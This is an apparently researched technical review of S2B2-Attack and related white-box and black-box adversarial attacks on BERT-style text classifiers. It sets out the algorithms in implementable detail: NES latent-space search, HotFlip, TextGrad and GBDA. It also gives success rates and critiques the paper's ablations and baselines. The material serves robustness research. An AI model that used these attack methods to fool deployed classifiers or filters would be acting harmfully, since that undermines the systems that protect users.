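The attacker first fine-tunes OPTIMUS on the dataset's training texts. Moraffah and Liu then run the following loop for each text they attack:

1. Encode the original text as a latent vector $z_0$ and choose a starting mean $\mu$.
2. Draw 20 displacements from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, and add each one to $z_0$.
3. Decode the 20 vectors into 20 texts.
4. Submit the texts to the classifier and compute a loss for each from its class probabilities.
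5. Estimate the gradient $\hat g$ from the losses and displacements, and update the mean: $\mu \leftarrow \mu - 0.01\,\hat g$.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat 50 times, for a total of 1,000 queries. The attacker then draws the final texts from the Gaussian around the learned mean.

Moraffah and Liu don't give the starting mean for the search, although zero is the obvious choice because it centres the search on the original text. They call 1,000 queries the maximum, but the published algorithm has no rule for stopping early. They also don't explain how many texts they draw at the end, or whether a misclassified text found during the search counts as a success. The attacker has to submit each final text to the classifier to find out whether it worked, and the 1,000 queries don't include these checks.

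### The loss

The loss for each text is the margin loss plus a penalty for changing the meaning:

$$L'(x) = L(x) + \lambda\,\big(1 - R(x_0, x)\big)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the margin loss, $x_0$ is the original text, $R$ is the BERTScore similarity, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The similarity in the earlier "good coffee" example was 0.92, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty would be $0.5 \times (1 - 0.92) = 0.04$.

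The similarity penalty is small compared with the margin loss, which is 2.20 for a classifier that gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. While the classifier is confident and correct, the margin almost entirely determines which samples have the lowest loss. The penalty matters more once some samples fool the classifier. Two misclassified texts both have a margin loss of 0. If their similarities to the original are 0.9 and 0.7, their penalised losses are 0.05 and 0.15, and the update favours the more similar one.

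Moraffah and Liu chose the weight $\lambda$ by grid search from 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. They also tested these weights and zero against RoBERTa, and found that as the weight increased, the attack succeeded less often but its texts stayed closer to the originals. They considered 0.5 and 1 the best compromises. They don't say whether they chose the weight on separate texts from the ones in their results. If they used the same texts, the reported results slightly overstate the attack's performance.

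### The five baselines

Moraffah and Liu fine-tuned three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, to classify AG News stories and IMDB and Yelp reviews. *LBA* (2026), a study of decision-based attacks, lists average text lengths of 43 words for AG News, 152 for Yelp and 215 for IMDB.

Moraffah and Liu compared S2B2-Attack with five other sentence-level attacks. One, by Zhao and colleagues, searches a GAN's latent space and uses only the predicted label. The other four come from the paraphrasing systems SCPN, SynPG and MAYA.

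SCPN (syntactically controlled paraphrase network) rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) describe the structure with a template made from the top two levels of a parse tree. The template for "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. One network expands the template into a full parse, and a second generates a sentence to match. The training data was more than 50 million sentence pairs made by translating Czech text back into English. In one example, SCPN rewrites "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which changes a sentiment classifier's prediction.

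Iyyer and colleagues used the classifier's answers in their test of SCPN, although Moraffah and Liu count it as a blind attack. They generated paraphrases from ten templates and counted a sentence as broken if at least one paraphrase changed a correct answer. By this measure, SCPN broke 41.8% of the sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, compared with 20.2% for ordinary back-translation.

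*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) reports that neither SCPN's paper nor its code explains how to select a template. The experimenters queried the classifier with all ten paraphrases of each sentence and kept the best one. Using a single paraphrase would have given a lower figure, so SCPN's result as a baseline depends on how many templates the experimenter tries. Moraffah and Liu used an implementation from the OpenAttack toolkit and don't state how many paraphrases they tried.

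*Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (Huang and Chang, 2021) introduced SynPG as a paraphrase generator, not an attack, and showed that it could help defend classifiers against SCPN. During training, one encoder receives the words of a sentence without their order, and another receives only its parse. The decoder learns to rebuild the sentence from the two, so training needs no paraphrase pairs. To paraphrase a sentence, the user keeps the words and supplies a different parse.

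This design loses some meaning, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. Huang and Chang acknowledge the problem and rely on the decoder to infer the more plausible order. They also set the maximum sentence length to 40 tokens, while an average IMDB review has about 215 words. Moraffah and Liu don't explain how they applied SynPG to whole reviews, and this mismatch may partly explain its poor results on IMDB.

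### MAYA

MAYA is the most important baseline for judging S2B2-Attack because it is the only one that also uses class probabilities. As described by Chen, Su and Wei (2021) in *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, MAYA first parses the sentence into constituents, such as noun phrases and clauses. Paraphrasing models then rewrite each constituent, including the whole sentence, while leaving the rest unchanged. MAYA discards candidates with more grammatical mistakes than the original and uses sentence embeddings to choose the rewrites most similar to it. It also generates candidates by masking each word in turn.

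The attacker then submits all the candidates to the classifier. If some paraphrases fool it, MAYA returns the one closest to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct label and repeats the process from there. When the best candidate is a masked sentence, a language model proposes replacement words and the attacker tests them.

Chen and colleagues used class probabilities in MAYA from the start, and only the version that receives just labels required an adaptation, although Moraffah and Liu describe "MAYA-score" as an extension of MAYA to the score-based setting. MAYA is a step-by-step search guided by class probabilities, without a gradient. Each round generates new candidates from the previous winner instead of choosing from a fixed list. S2B2-Attack is therefore new in its use of a learned distribution, but it is not the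 first sentence-level attack to use class probabilities.

For their comparison, Moraffah and Liu used a "sentence-level variation" of MAYA, which they don't define further. The choice of variation could make a large difference. Chen and colleagues tested MAYA and restricted versions of it against BERT on sentiment sentences. Rewriting only whole sentences succeeded on 12.9%, rewriting phrases on 51.9%, and the full method on 98.8%.

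On AG News, the full MAYA attack succeeded against Chen and colleagues' BERT classifier on 93.1% of texts, with an average of 203 queries. They also trained a network to imitate MAYA's choices so that the attacker could test fewer candidates, and this version succeeded on 81.0% with 42 queries. S2B2-Attack's 81.2% with up to 1,000 queries doesn't look impressive next to these results, but the comparison isn't fair because the studies used different classifiers and constraints, and full MAYA can replace single words. S2B2-Attack did beat a restricted version of MAYA.

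### Success, similarity and fluency

The table gives the results against BERT. The numbers in brackets are Universal Sentence Encoder similarities to the originals, where higher is better.

| Attack | Feedback | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2B2-Attack | Class probabilities | 81.2% (0.72) | 62.2% (0.65) | 66.9% (0.71) |
| MAYA-score | Class probabilities | 75.2% (0.56) | 54.7% (0.46) | 52.8% (0.48) |
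| MAYA-decision | Label | 71.3% (0.54) | 49.8% (0.46) | 48.9% (0.48) |
| GAN-based | Label | 70.2% (0.62) | 44.6% (0.51) | 38.6% (0.48) |
| SCPN | None | 63.4% (0.58) | 38.2% (0.44) | 48.2% (0.45) |
| SynPG | None | 66.8% (0.51) | 35.1% (0.39) | 45.1% (0.39) |

S2B2-Attack also had the highest success rate against RoBERTa and XLNet, which were about as vulnerable as BERT. On AG News, its success rates against them were 83.6% and 80.9%. Across all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, its lead over MAYA-score ranged from 5.6 to 14.1 percentage points, averaged 9.1, and was largest on reviews.

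An attack can usually raise its success rate by making larger changes, but S2B2-Attack succeeded more often than the other attacks and also kept its texts closer to the originals. On Yelp, its similarity score was 0.71, and no other attack exceeded 0.48. Moraffah and Liu sensibly measured similarity with a different score from the BERTScore in their loss, although the two are probably correlated.

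Moraffah and Liu conclude from these results that attacks do better when they use more feedback. The results mostly support this, but against BERT on Yelp, the GAN-based attack did worse than both blind attacks even though it sees the labels. The same happened with RoBERTa and XLNet. The attacks also differ in how they generate text, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the generation method.

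S2B2-Attack did best on grammar as well as perplexity. Its error-increase score, measured with LanguageTool, was 1.45 on IMDB and 1.67 on Yelp, compared with 1.83 and 2.17 for the best of the other attacks. MAYA's scores are puzzling because its rules reject any paraphrase with more grammatical mistakes than the original, so a version that only paraphrases should never increase the number of errors. Either this version omitted the rule, or the two papers use different methods to count errors.

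The precision of the results is also hard to judge, because Moraffah and Liu don't report the number of texts they attacked, the classifiers' original accuracy or any repeated runs. With 500 texts per dataset, the number that *LBA* uses, each success rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points. That error would be too large for a lead of four points to be convincing, but not for the leads on Yelp.

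### How much comes from the latent space?

Moraffah and Liu combined each of three text generators with up to four search methods to separate the effect of the generator from that of the search. "Blind" uses no feedback. "Label" checks whether candidates fool the classifier. "Lowest probability" picks the candidate for which the classifier gives the correct label the lowest probability. The classifier is BERT throughout.

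| Search method | VAE | GAN | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AG News** | | | |
| Blind | 69.1% | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Label | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.1% |
| Lowest probability | 77.3% | 73.1% | 75.2% |
| NES | 81.2% | – | – |
| **IMDB** | | | |
| Blind | 40.1% | 38.9% | 38.2% |
| Label | 45.9% | 44.6% | 42.9% |
| Lowest probability | 52.3% | 57.4% | 54.7% |
| NES | 62.2% | – | – |

(The paper prints the GAN's 57.4% as "0.57.4", presumably a typing error.)

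Most of the attack's success on AG News doesn't depend on NES. Sampling from the VAE without feedback already reached 69.1%, or 85% of the final success rate. Checking labels added 6.3 points, choosing the lowest probability added 1.9, and NES added the last 3.9. On IMDB, sampling without feedback reached 64% of the final rate, and NES added 9.9 points to the lowest-probability search. NES therefore seems more useful on reviews, where unguided rewordings fail more often.

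The VAE did not always outperform the other generators. With the lowest-probability search on IMDB, it had the worst success rate of the three, but its texts were more similar to the originals, at 0.56 compared with 0.50 for the GAN and 0.46 for paraphrases. This comparison suggests that the VAE's most consistent benefit is that it changes the text less.

The high blind success rates are somewhat suspect, because a good news classifier shouldn't change its answer for 69% of faithful paraphrases. Some of the samples probably changed the subject, so the classifier may have been right to label them differently.

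### Problems with the ablation

Moraffah and Liu say they left the similarity penalty out of every method in this comparison. But the NES results, including similarities of 0.7210 on AG News and 0.6493 on IMDB, are identical to those in the main experiment, which is supposed to include the penalty. Their plot shows that the penalty affects both success and similarity, so the same results can't be correct for both an attack with it and an attack without it.

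The NES figures were more likely copied from the main experiment. On IMDB, similarity in the VAE's space was 0.50 for blind sampling, 0.56 for the lowest-probability search and 0.65 for NES. There is no obvious reason for NES to score so much higher without a penalty. If the NES row does include the penalty, the comparison may understate the success rate of NES, because the penalty makes the attack less successful. The penalty would also give NES an unfair advantage on similarity.

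The paraphrase column has a similar problem. Moraffah and Liu say that it uses MAYA's paraphrases, but its blind results are identical to SCPN's in the main table, including the similarities, while its lowest-probability results are identical to MAYA-score's. The column therefore seems to use two different paraphrasers, so it can't isolate the effect of the search method.

Moraffah and Liu mark NES as inapplicable to the GAN, and so did not test it there, because they consider the GAN's search space discrete. But the GAN's latent vectors are continuous. Its decoded sentences are discrete, as are those of OPTIMUS, the VAE they did test. NES only needs to sample vectors and compute losses, so it would run on the GAN without modification. That experiment would have tested whether NES helps in general or only with this VAE.

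An attacker could define a search distribution over SCPN's twenty paraphrase templates by giving each one a probability, then use the score-function estimator to adjust the probabilities. Iyyer and colleagues had already suggested that a signal from the classifier might guide the choice of template.

The last gap is that Moraffah and Liu state a query budget only for S2B2-Attack, which could make 1,000 queries per text. They give none for the other attacks or for the other rows of the ablation. *LBA* handles this better by giving every attack the same limit and counting the queries an attack makes to find its starting point. Its largest budgets are 300 queries for AG News, 600 for Yelp and 1,000 for IMDB.

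Extra attempts can raise a success rate even when the search is no better. If every IMDB review had the same 40.1% chance of yielding a misclassified text on each draw from the VAE, two draws would succeed on $1 - 0.599^2$, or 64%, of reviews, which is more than NES achieved. Real reviews differ, so extra draws would help less. But unless the other search methods also had 1,000 draws, nobody can tell how much of NES's lead comes from moving the mean and how much from more draws.

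### How far can the mean move?

Moraffah and Liu don't report how far the learned mean ends up from its starting point, but their published settings are enough to calculate an upper limit. This report's calculation does not appear in their paper.

Let $f(\delta)$ be the penalised loss of the text decoded from $z_0 + \delta$, and let $u$ be any direction of length 1. From the Gaussian formula, the slope of the expected loss in that direction is

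$$u \cdot \nabla_\mu J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)\,(u \cdot \varepsilon)\right]$$

The quantity $u \cdot \varepsilon$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expectation is therefore the covariance between the loss and $u \cdot \varepsilon$, and a covariance can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. If $s$ is the largest standard deviation of the loss at any point in the search, the gradient's length is at most $s/\sigma$.

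Each update moves the mean by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient, on average. After $T$ updates, the expected displacement satisfies

$$\left\lVert \mathbb{E}[\mu_T - \mu_0] \right\rVert \le \frac{T\eta s}{\sigma} = \frac{50 \times 0.01 \times s}{1} = 0.5\,s$$

To estimate $s$, suppose that a two-label classifier never gives the correct label a probability above 0.999. The margin loss then lies between 0 and 6.91. Its standard deviation is at most half that range, which it reaches only when the samples split evenly between the two extremes. Ignoring the small penalty, the displacement is therefore at most about 1.7. With a less extreme standard deviation of 2, the limit is 1.

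By comparison, the noise in each sample has a length of about 5.7 if the latent space has 32 dimensions. The mean can therefore move only a small part of each sample's distance from the centre. With a displacement of 1, the starting and final distributions still overlap by 62%.

The mean also wanders because each gradient estimate contains random error. In 32 dimensions, with an average loss that starts around 6 and a standard deviation of 2, this adds roughly 0.5 over the whole search. The error has no preferred direction, so it doesn't help the attack.

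The limit assumes that the attack uses plain gradient descent on the raw losses, as Moraffah and Liu describe. If their code standardised the losses, $s$ would be 1 and the limit would be about 0.5. If it used the Adam optimiser, each of the 32 coordinates could move by about 0.5, for a total distance of up to 2.8.

### Would random sampling do as well?

Even a small shift of the mean can make a sample much more likely to fool the classifier. Suppose the average loss for one text is 6.2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the loss falls linearly along one direction. A sample fools the classifier only if its loss falls 3.1 standard deviations below the average, to zero, which happens about 0.1% of the time. If the search moves the mean by the maximum of 1 in that direction, the average loss falls to 4.2 and the chance of success rises to 1.8%.

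An attacker who tests only one text after the NES search will almost certainly fail, even though the search makes success more likely. Submitting 1,000 samples from the original distribution without NES gives a 62% chance of at least one success. If the NES attacker also keeps any success found during the search, the chance is above 99%, because all 1,000 samples count and the later ones are more likely to succeed.

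This is a favourable case for NES, since the loss is perfectly linear and the mean moves as far as it can. If 5% of a text's samples succeed, 1,000 random draws would almost certainly include a success, so NES could add nothing. If a text's neighbourhood contains no misclassified versions, neither method would work. Moving the mean should help mostly with texts between these extremes, and finding out how common they are requires an experiment.

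The right control for S2B2-Attack is best-of-1,000 sampling. The attacker would keep the mean at zero, decode 1,000 samples, submit them all and return the misclassified text most similar to the original. S2B2-Attack would choose from its own 1,000 texts in the same way. Both methods would then use the same decoder, number of queries and selection rule, so any difference in results would come from learning the mean. The blind and lowest-probability rows in the ablation can't serve as this control because Moraffah and Liu don't state how many samples those methods used.

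The similarity results also suggest that selection plays a part. If the mean starts at zero, blind samples are already centred on the original text and should be about as similar to it as the fixed noise allows. Yet NES raised the average similarity on IMDB from 0.50 to 0.65. The penalty can hardly have done this by moving the mean, since by the same calculation as before it can move it by at most $0.5\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the BERTScore. With $\lambda = 1$ and a standard deviation of 0.1, that is 0.05, or less than 1% of the noise length.

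Choosing the most similar of many successful texts could easily produce an increase of that size. The code may also differ from the published description, for example in its optimiser or starting mean.

### Limits and newer classifiers

Moraffah and Liu list as a limitation that the attack needs the dataset's training texts to fine-tune OPTIMUS. An outsider attacking a commercial classifier wouldn't normally have these. The VAE learns without labels, so similar public texts, such as other restaurant reviews, might be good enough, but Moraffah and Liu didn't test this. S2B2-Attack also had more information about the datasets than the SCPN baseline, which ran with its existing pretrained weights.

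Another limitation is the amount of computation needed to train more robust classifiers with the attack. Each training step would require new samples from the learned distributions, and finding one distribution takes up to 1,000 decoded texts. Moraffah and Liu say adversarial training would need a more efficient sampling method.

They also say that the attack doesn't work on classifiers that use generative models such as GPT and T5. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2024, because many people classify text by asking a large language model (LLM) for the label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks such classifiers, in which the model answers in ordinary words and software maps the answer to a label. An attacker who sees only that answer can't compute the margin loss.

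But the limitation may not apply to every generative model. If the provider reveals the probabilities of the possible answers, an attacker can normalise them and use them as class probabilities. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) attacks ordinary classifiers using a margin like S2B2-Attack's, without the cut-off at zero. It extends the method to LLM classifiers by placing the text between two parts of a prompt. That attack changes characters, so it doesn't show that a latent-space search would succeed, but NES doesn't depend on what kind of model produces the probabilities.

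The classifiers in Moraffah and Liu's experiments date from 2018 and 2019, and there appears to be no published test of S2B2-Attack on a newer one. Old targets remain common in this field. In 2026, for example, Singh and colleagues tested their evolutionary attack on BERT and two older types of network. *LBA* includes large language models among its targets, but it studies attacks that use only the predicted labels.

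Some indirect evidence suggests that newer classifiers remain sensitive to rephrasing. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested ModernBERT, a newer BERT-style model, as a detector of AI-generated text. Even after training on adversarial examples, the detector caught only about 51% of AI-generated texts that a paraphraser had rewritten, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, detecting AI-generated text differs from classifying sentiment or news, because paraphrasing may remove the features that a detector relies on.

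As of October 2026, S2B2-Attack also appears to have no independent replication. Moraffah and Liu promised to release their code when the paper was accepted, but the conference's online entry for it has only a PDF and a video. Arizona State University has advertised the method for licensing since August 2025, on a page that links to the paper but not to code. Without the code, outsiders can't check the starting mean, the optimiser or the rule for choosing the final text, all of which affect how much NES contributed to the results.

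## Comparison with attacks that use the classifier's gradients

S2B2-Attack uses up to 1,000 queries per text to make noisy estimates of a gradient. A white-box attacker gets exact derivatives from one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, which together typically take about as much computation as three queries. BERT represents each token with 768 numbers, so the backward pass for a 20-token sentence returns 15,360 derivatives. By the linear formula given earlier, NES would need about 65,000 queries to estimate a gradient of that size with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the true one. In a 32-dimensional latent space, it would need about 140.

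These derivatives describe the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, but the attacker has to replace a whole token. One crude solution picks words at random and replaces each with the word that best matches the gradient's direction, judged by signs alone. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compared this method with five other attacks and rated only this one's success rate as low. Better methods use the gradient to choose among real words.

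### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect of every possible substitution from a single gradient. If $e(a)$ is the embedding of the current token at position $i$ and $e(b)$ is the embedding of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the loss is

$$\Delta L \approx \big(e(b) - e(a)\big)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L$$

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, "tasty" is at (1.0, 0.2), and the gradient of the margin loss there is (2, −1). Replacing "tasty" with "delicious" at (1.1, 0.5) should change the loss by $0.1 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 1 = -0.1$. Replacing it with "flavourful" at (0.6, 0.4) should change the loss by $-0.4 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = -1.0$, so the attacker would try "flavourful" first.

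If each of 20 words has 50 possible substitutes, one forward and one backward pass are enough to rank all 1,000 swaps. An attacker without gradients would need 1,000 queries to rank them, as many as S2B2-Attack uses for its whole search. The ranking is approximate because it assumes the loss changes linearly from one word to the other. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap, and a beam search keeps several partly edited texts at a time. With $b$ texts in the beam and $r$ swaps, the attack takes about $br$ passes in each direction.

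HotFlip's main target was a classifier that reads AG News stories one character at a time. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one story changed the classifier's label from World (57% confidence) to Sci/Tech (95% confidence). The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. The edits lowered crowd workers' median accuracy only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

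Published success rates for replacing whole words vary widely. Ebrahimi and colleagues required substitutes to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and left out common function words. With at most two swaps per sentence, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*, reimplemented the word-level attack against BERT with looser rules and reduced its accuracy on IMDB from 90.4% to 8.2%, a success rate of about 91%. The classifiers differ, but the rules on acceptable substitutes probably explain much of the gap.

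The same paper adds insertions and deletions to HotFlip's replacements. Its VL-Attack places a special blank token in the text and uses the gradient there to choose a word to insert. It chooses deletions by comparing each token with the blank. The attack lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 3.5% while changing only 1.3% of tokens. However, the classifier must learn during fine-tuning that the blank token means nothing, so the attacker needs influence over the classifier's training as well as access to its gradients.

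### TextGrad and projected gradients

HotFlip commits to one swap at a time. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack on images, instead changes all the inputs together, and then moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the attack's limits. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TEXTGRAD*, adapted it to text by giving the attacker continuous variables to adjust. For each position $i$, $z_i$ is the probability of changing the token, and $u_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing candidate $s_{ij}$ if it changes. A masked language model such as BERT proposes the candidates. The limits are

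$$0 \le z_i \le 1, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k, \qquad u_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j u_{ij} = 1$$

where $k$ is the largest number of changes allowed. If a gradient step produces position probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 but $k = 1$, the projection subtracts 0.3 from each and replaces the negative result with zero, leaving 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

In each iteration, TextGrad draws 20 real edited texts from these probabilities, computes the gradient at each one, and averages the results. The embedding at position $i$ is $(1 - z_i)\,e(x_i) + z_i\sum_j u_{ij}\,e(s_{ij})$. If a sampled text uses candidate $j$ there, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$ is

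$$\big(e(s_{ij}) - e(x_i)\big)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L$$

TextGrad averages HotFlip's estimate over many versions of the sentence instead of computing it at one. The true derivative of the expected loss with respect to $z_i$ is the average difference in loss between making the swap and not making it. TextGrad approximates this difference linearly, so drawing more samples reduces the noise but not the bias.

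The loss is the margin loss plus a fluency penalty. The attack runs for 20 iterations, tests 20 sampled texts, and returns the successful one with the lowest perplexity. If none succeeds, it can restart up to ten times. Each start therefore takes 400 forward and backward passes, compared with one for a single gradient.

The table gives success rates against BERT on movie-review sentences (SST-2) and news stories. "Greedy" is a search that chooses from the same candidate words as TextGrad but uses queries instead of gradients. BAE-R and BBA are published attacks that also use only queries.

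| Attack | Uses gradients | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | Yes | 93.5% | 74.5% |
| TextGrad without restarts | Yes | 90.3% | 68.9% |
| TextGrad without restarts or sampling | Yes | 78.3% | 54.2% |
| GBDA | Yes | 85.7% | 70.3% |
| HotFlip | Yes | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| Greedy | No | 87.8% | 60.4% |
| BAE-R | No | 86.6% | 68.0% |
| BBA | No | 86.0% | 74.7% |

An attack that uses gradients can still do worse than a good search. HotFlip had the lowest success rate on both datasets. TextGrad without restarts or sampling did worse than the greedy search, but it did better with sampling. This is some evidence that learning a distribution over texts helps, however the attacker estimates its gradient.

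The success rates also count many texts that people would label differently from the original. Four annotators judged 100 of TextGrad's successful SST-2 examples, and on average 43.5% kept their original sentiment, compared with 39.75% for BAE-R.

The speed of gradient attacks is especially useful for adversarial training, for which Moraffah and Liu consider their own attack too computationally intensive. Hou and colleagues cut TextGrad to five iterations and trained BERT on the resulting texts. This raised BERT's accuracy under the full attack from 6% to 51% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered sentences from 93% to 80%. Ebrahimi and colleagues had earlier trained their character-level classifier on HotFlip's examples, which reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 69% without lowering accuracy on unaltered text.

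### GBDA

GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack) is the white-box attack most similar to S2B2-Attack. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, describe a search for a distribution of adversarial texts, three years before Moraffah and Liu's paper. Their distribution is the table of token probabilities described earlier, covering the whole vocabulary. GBDA stores it as a table of unrestricted numbers, $\Theta$, and converts each row with a softmax:

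$$\pi_i = \mathrm{softmax}(\Theta_i), \qquad x_i \sim \mathrm{Categorical}(\pi_i)$$

The attacker wants to minimise the expected loss of these samples, but can't backpropagate through a random choice of token. GBDA replaces the choice with a Gumbel-softmax sample, which is a set of weights on all the tokens:

$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

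Each $g_{ij}$ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, which an attacker can generate as $-\ln(-\ln r)$ with $r$ uniform between 0 and 1. Because the noise has this distribution, the token with the largest $\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij}$ is an exact sample from $\pi_i$. The lower the temperature $T$, the closer that token's weight is to 1. Suppose "tasty" and "delicious" have equal entries in the table and their noise values are 0.5 and −0.3. At $T = 1$, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. At $T = 0.1$, they are 0.9997 and 0.0003.

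The classifier then receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, $e(\tilde\pi_i) = \sum_j \tilde\pi_{ij}\,e(j)$. This average changes smoothly with $\Theta$, so backpropagation gives a derivative for every entry in the table. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(e(\tilde\pi)) + \lambda_{\mathrm{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\,(1 - R(x_0, \tilde\pi))\,\big]$$

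The first term is the margin loss, except that it reaches zero only when the wrong label leads by a set margin. $R$ is the BERTScore similarity to the original text $x_0$, as in S2B2-Attack. The fluency penalty, NLL, extends a language model's negative log-likelihood to mixtures of tokens:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) = -\sum_i \sum_j \tilde\pi_{ij} \ln p\big(j \mid e(\tilde\pi_1), \dots, e(\tilde\pi_{i-1})\big)$$

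In one example, a World story about Turkey's talks with the European Union, the attack without this penalty produced non-words such as "Thecom" and "accessrage". With the penalty, the text was more readable, but the "European Commission" became the "eurozone Union" and the talks were with Barcelona. The classifier labelled both versions Business.

The entry for each original token starts at 12 or 15, and all the others start at zero. With about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, a value of 15 gives the original token a probability of 98.5%. The attack makes 100 updates with ten samples each, or 1,000 forward and backward passes. It then samples up to 100 real texts and stops at the first that fools the classifier. Guo and colleagues include this check because a low loss on mixtures doesn't guarantee that every real sample is adversarial.

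The table shows BERT's accuracy after the attack. For the last three columns, the attacker learned the distribution on a GPT-2-based classifier and then tried its samples on BERT. Similarities are Universal Sentence Encoder scores.

| Dataset | No attack | White-box | Similarity | From GPT-2 | Similarity | Queries to BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 0.82 | 8.8% | 0.69 | 107 |
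| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% | 0.92 | 2.6% | 0.83 | 43 |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 0.92 | 8.5% | 0.92 | 116 |

The white-box results correspond to success rates of 95% to 97%, compared with 62% to 81% for S2B2-Attack on the same datasets. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much of this gap is due to gradients, or which attack is stronger. The two attacks faced different copies of BERT, and one-for-one swaps keep similarity high because most of the tokens stay the same. GBDA's success rate also depends heavily on its settings. When Hou and colleagues ran it on AG News, they found the texts poor unless they set the similarity weight to 200, the top of the recommended range. With that weight it succeeded on 70%, compared with S2B2-Attack's 81%.

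### Relaxed samples and the score-function estimator

An attacker who could see only class probabilities could still learn GBDA's table. For a table of softmax probabilities, the score-function estimator uses

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \Theta_{ij}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x)\,(\mathbf{1}[x_i = j] - \pi_{ij})\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x_i = j]$ is 1 if the sampled text has token $j$ in position $i$ and 0 otherwise. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, used both estimators for the same distribution. Their goal was to make a classifier perform a different task by translating that task's inputs into its vocabulary. They trained the table of token probabilities with Gumbel-softmax when they had the classifier's weights. When they had only its labels, they kept the table and switched to REINFORCE, with a reward of +1 for a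 correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

The relaxed estimator is usually less noisy because backpropagation separates the effects of different words. The score-function estimator uses only one loss per sampled text, so it needs many samples to separate these effects. Suppose a sentence has 20 replaceable words with one substitute each, every substitute has probability 0.5, and each one lowers the loss by $w$ regardless of the others. The true derivative for each substitute's entry is $-w/4$. Even with a perfect baseline, one score-function sample has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{19}\,w/4$, or 4.4 times the size of the derivative, because the other 19 words add noise.

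If the loss is also linear between the two embeddings, the estimate from one relaxed sample at $T = 1$ has a mean of $-w/6$ and a standard deviation 0.45 times the size of that mean. The attacker would need about 95 score-function samples to match that precision. On average, the relaxed estimate is a third too small for every word, so it still points in the right direction.

The bias is more serious when the loss isn't linear. A classifier learns from real tokens, so its training doesn't determine how it should treat a mixture of "tasty" and "delicious". Suppose "tasty" has a loss of 2.20 and "delicious" a loss of 1.50, with equal probabilities. The true derivative for "delicious" is $-0.175$, so its probability should rise. But suppose also that a mixture with one quarter "delicious" has a loss of 0, and that the loss changes linearly on either side. At $T = 1$, the relaxed derivative is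 $+0.05$. The attack would then tend to lower the probability of "delicious", and taking more samples would make this mistake more likely.

Lowering the temperature brings the mixtures closer to real tokens but adds noise. In the 20-word example, a temperature of 0.1 gives an average of about $-0.248w$, almost the true value, but the standard deviation rises from 0.45 to 2.4 times the average. Neekhara and colleagues started at a high temperature and reduced it during training.

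The score-function estimator has no bias of this kind because every loss is computed on a real text. Standardising the losses, as some NES attacks do, adds a different and usually smaller distortion. Yang and colleagues report lower variance and better results from Gumbel samples than from alternatives such as REINFORCE, but they tested a network trained to choose edits for many texts at once. For single texts, there appears to be no published comparison of the two estimators on the same distribution and classifier, although the experiment would be simple to run with GBDA's table.

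The relaxed estimator also requires every part of the attacker's objective to accept mixtures of tokens and provide a gradient, while NES requires neither. GBDA's language model must share the classifier's vocabulary. Hou and colleagues could test GBDA only on BERT because GBDA's official code had no suitable language model for their other two classifiers.

### Gradients through a decoder

A white-box attacker could also search S2B2-Attack's latent space with gradients instead of NES. But the decoder chooses tokens one at a time and feeds each choice into the next step, so the attacker would need a relaxed sample at every step.

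Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, tried a simple gradient attack on AG News. They encoded each news story as a vector $z$, moved every coordinate by 0.05 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and decoded the result. The attack changed the classifier's answer for about 15% to 33% of stories, depending on the original topic. They don't explain how the gradient passes through the decoder's choice of words, and they don't compare the attack with any others.

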